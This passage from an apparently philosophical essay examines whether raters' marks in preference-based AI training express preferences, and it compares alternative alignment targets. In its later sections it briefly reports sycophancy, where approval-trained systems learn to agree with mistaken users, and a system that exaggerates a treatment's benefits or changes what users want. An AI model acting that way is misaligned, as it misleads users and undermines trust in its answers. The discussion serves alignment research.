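However narrow the rater's judgement was, she marked B, so on Hausman's account she had a total preference for marking B over marking A. The preferentist could appeal to this preference, but like the examiner's, it is between two ways of marking, and the engineer wanted to know about the two answers.

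### What the rater ranks

A rater could be ranking any of three things. She could rank the outputs as things to read, and like A better because it tells her what she wants to know. She could rank ways for the system to behave, and might then favour B because the system will give the same answer to strangers who may have liver disease. Or she could rank her own options at work, marking A or marking B.

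Dana, Eli and Fay all rate the two answers for the same company. Dana likes A, Eli likes B, and Fay has no view. The guidelines favour B, and each rater gets a bonus for agreeing with a checker, who they think is 90% likely to choose B. Suppose marking the answer they like is worth 3 units to Dana and Eli, following the guidelines is worth 2 to everyone, and the bonus is worth 5. The expected value of the bonus is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for marking B and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for marking A.

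| | Dana: mark A | Dana: mark B | Eli: mark A | Eli: mark B | Fay: mark A | Fay: mark B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the answer they like | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Following the guidelines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected bonus | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

All three mark B and have a total preference for marking B, yet one likes A better, one likes B better and one doesn't care. We can therefore infer very little from their marks about which output each of them likes better. With these weights, Dana would have marked A only if marking the answer she liked had been worth more than 6 units to her.

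If the company rewrote its guidelines to favour frank answers, and the checker became 90% likely to choose A, Dana, Eli and Fay would all mark A. Dana's total for A would be 9.5, and Eli's and Fay's would each be 6.5. Nobody's opinion of either answer would have changed. Hausman could easily explain the new marks, since marking A would now have different consequences. But a reward model scores the answers, so an engineer who fitted one to the new marks would conclude that A had become the better answer.

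Dropping the bonus would help only a little. Dana would then mark A, by 3 to 2, but Eli would still mark B because he likes it, and Fay would still mark B because of the guidelines.

The preferentist's best case is a rater who ranks ways for the system to behave. If Dana thinks a chatbot should give strangers the cautious answer, and would mark B for that reason even without a bonus, her mark expresses a total preference that includes a norm. Some raters seem to think this way, like those who overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system a norm. But the table leaves out Dana's view of how the system should behave, and she would mark B whatever her view was.

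### Whether a preference is a target

Even if a mark expresses Dana's considered view of how the system should behave, engineers still need a reason to train the system to satisfy it. This is clearest with her preference for marking B, which she satisfied by marking it. The best way to serve the concerns behind that preference might be to raise her pay.

Developers have other targets to choose from. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel. It warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that someone has come to want less because less was available. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen et al., 2024) includes a similar list and adds that people have preferences about how *others* behave.

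These are mainly objections to revealed preferences, but a total ranking can also reflect prejudice or lowered hopes. It is also more likely than a ranking by enjoyment to include opinions about other people's conduct, because many moral norms concern how others behave.

The main theoretical argument for making preferences the target is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out as it applies to AI. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

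U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem requires complete preferences and doesn't supply the weights. Calling equal weights fair also requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the theorem applies most intuitively to welfare preferences, which leave out other people's welfare. This is a problem for a preferentist who relies on Hausman. The broad concept makes it easier to call a rater's mark a preference, because it lets norms in. But when preferences include norms and concern for others, adding them up can count the same interest twice, as it did with Cara's concern for Ana's treatment, so the preferentist needs a narrower concept to defend the sum.

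Training also combines raters' preferences by a method that few people would think of as a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that standard reward modelling with many raters amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 60 × 2 = 120 points. Y gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer X to Y. This may be reasonable, since nobody ranks Y last. But a majority vote between X and Y would choose X, and we can't tell from the raters' preferences which rule to use.

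For some questions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not count raters equally. If most raters don't notice that a joke demeans a minority, their ratings will train the system to tell it. Designers could give more weight to the people the joke might harm, who may also know more about its effects. In the copyright example, they could let authors veto the use of their stories, regardless of what most users would enjoy. A preferentist can support either policy if people would prefer it on reflection, but that changes the target from the preferences raters expressed to ones they might have.

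### Two ways to repair the reading

A company that wanted raters' total evaluations could ask for them. It could pay a flat rate and ask: "Considering everything you think matters, including other people and any rules you accept, which answer should the system give to someone who asks this?" That wording specifies the system's behaviour as the object of evaluation and invites raters to include everything they think matters. Dana could then mark whichever answer she thought right without losing money.

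Some raters would have no total ranking to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between a democracy where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and still not be indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one country wouldn't settle the matter. If the form offered only A, B and "equal", this person would have to report something untrue, so the company would need to add "I can't say which is better".

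A total answer also doesn't show how the rater reached it. If Dana favours B because a stranger might have liver disease, she might favour A for a user who has just reported a healthy liver, but the company couldn't tell this from her mark alone. It could ask her to write down her reasons, as some projects already do, but it would then depend on those reasons, as well as her ranking, to handle new cases.

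The alternative repair is to treat marks as evidence of what people care about, rather than as preferences between outputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this when they describe elicited preferences as "information". This approach resembles the evidential view of welfare, and a machine in Russell's assistance game would treat a mark the same way. How much we can learn from a mark then depends on the conditions in which the rater made it.

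Suppose an engineer initially thinks a rater is equally likely to like A or B. With the bonus, 98% of raters who like B mark B, but so do 90% of those who like A. After seeing a mark for B, the engineer should put the chance that the rater likes B at 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. Without the bonus or the guidelines, those figures might be 90% and 20%, and the same mark would raise the chance to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%.

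These percentages are hard to find. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. To allow for mistakes, a machine needs information about which mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even if we favour the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour, we can't rule out that the person is systematically choosing what they like least. The critics suggest assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. This assumption is sensible, but we can't get it from the marks themselves.

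The evidential repair seems the better of the two for existing datasets, since nobody can go back and ask those raters a different question. It also shifts the dispute to what the marks are evidence of. Russell can treat them as evidence of preferences over complete futures, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can treat them as evidence of a standard such as harmlessness, without either having to decide whether the marks themselves were preferences. A preferentist then no longer needs Hausman's broad concept to defend using the data, but still has to argue that preferences are the right target.

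### Other targets for alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these would come from an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant respects the user's values, admits when two options are hard to compare, and may refuse to help someone harm others. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but knowing that a user wants to send a cruel message doesn't oblige it to write one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li 2026), a survey of the debate, gives the example of AI in a hospital. Nurses may prioritize holistic care while doctors prioritize accurate diagnosis, and a system trained on their pooled preferences could blur a difference that matters to both.

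Negotiation has drawbacks too. Li points out that participatory methods require communities to work out and communicate their values, so the results may be better where people already have good institutions for this. That could widen existing inequalities.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, to which Zhi-Xuan also contributed, proposes richer "thick models" of value, which should separate lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure, and record how values support one another. When two groups disagree about free speech, a preference model shows only that they rank it differently. A thick model could record that one group values it as a means to truth, while the other gives human dignity priority, so that each could respond to the other's reasons. In another example, an assistant works out that a user asking about health means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

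The same paper has a good argument against correcting preferences instead. Economists have proposed counting only preferences that are well informed, or that people form when free from addiction. But someone has to decide how much information is enough and which conditions distort a choice, and a preference ranking doesn't contain the answer. Even choosing which comparisons to show people requires some idea of what they might value. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, a researcher has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind could reveal it.

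This argument applies to thick models as well. Someone has to decide what counts as a value rather than a fad. The proposal relies partly on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, and most people have sometimes been wrong about that. Its supporters also say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They are just as critical of developers' current practice of writing values down as text in constitutions and model specifications. They argue that ordinary language leaves too much open, so a moderation system might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

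*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a more definite standard, a fixed floor for all AI systems. Competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. Developers would test these against something other than approval. For accuracy, they could check whether the claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. For competence, they could check whether patients recovered rather than whether they liked the advice.

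Kazeev and Phan's best evidence is sycophancy. Raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, so systems trained on approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. They don't think grading outcomes is enough either. A doctor who exaggerates how well a treatment works may persuade more patients to finish it, and a system trained only on recoveries could learn to exaggerate too. So they make honesty a limit that no benefit can override.

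Kazeev and Phan agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in rejecting preferentism but distrust negotiated standards, because people with dangerous values could negotiate dangerous standards. One objection is that someone still has to choose the minimum standard. The objections they consider include democratic legitimacy and cultural bias. They admit that in practice a system's standard of integrity can only be somewhat higher than that of the society around it, since users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Some governments also require models to endorse particular claims. If a claim is false, the requirement conflicts with the standard of integrity, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

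A preferentist might add that the floor itself seems to be an informed preference, since Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. Kazeev and Phan could reply that people's aspirations explain why we should adopt the standard of accuracy, while the facts determine whether an answer meets it. A false claim about painkillers would fail that standard even if every rater liked it.

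*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem for anyone who wants to start from what people prefer now. It argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, including with AI. A system that satisfies users may have respected their choices or changed what they want into something easier to provide, and we can't tell which by measuring satisfaction. Russell raises the same worry when he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. To answer him, we would have to say which changes in preference are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how.

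Raters' comparisons would still be useful under any of these proposals. Both answers about wine and painkillers could be accurate, honest and lawful, and both could come from something that fits the ideal of a good assistant. Outcome data might show that one prevents more overdoses while the other leaves more people well informed. Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between goals like these as a legitimate trade-off on which people may differ. To make that choice, a developer needs to know how people weigh caution against information when they consider everything they think relevant, and a rating made to match the guidelines doesn't reveal this.
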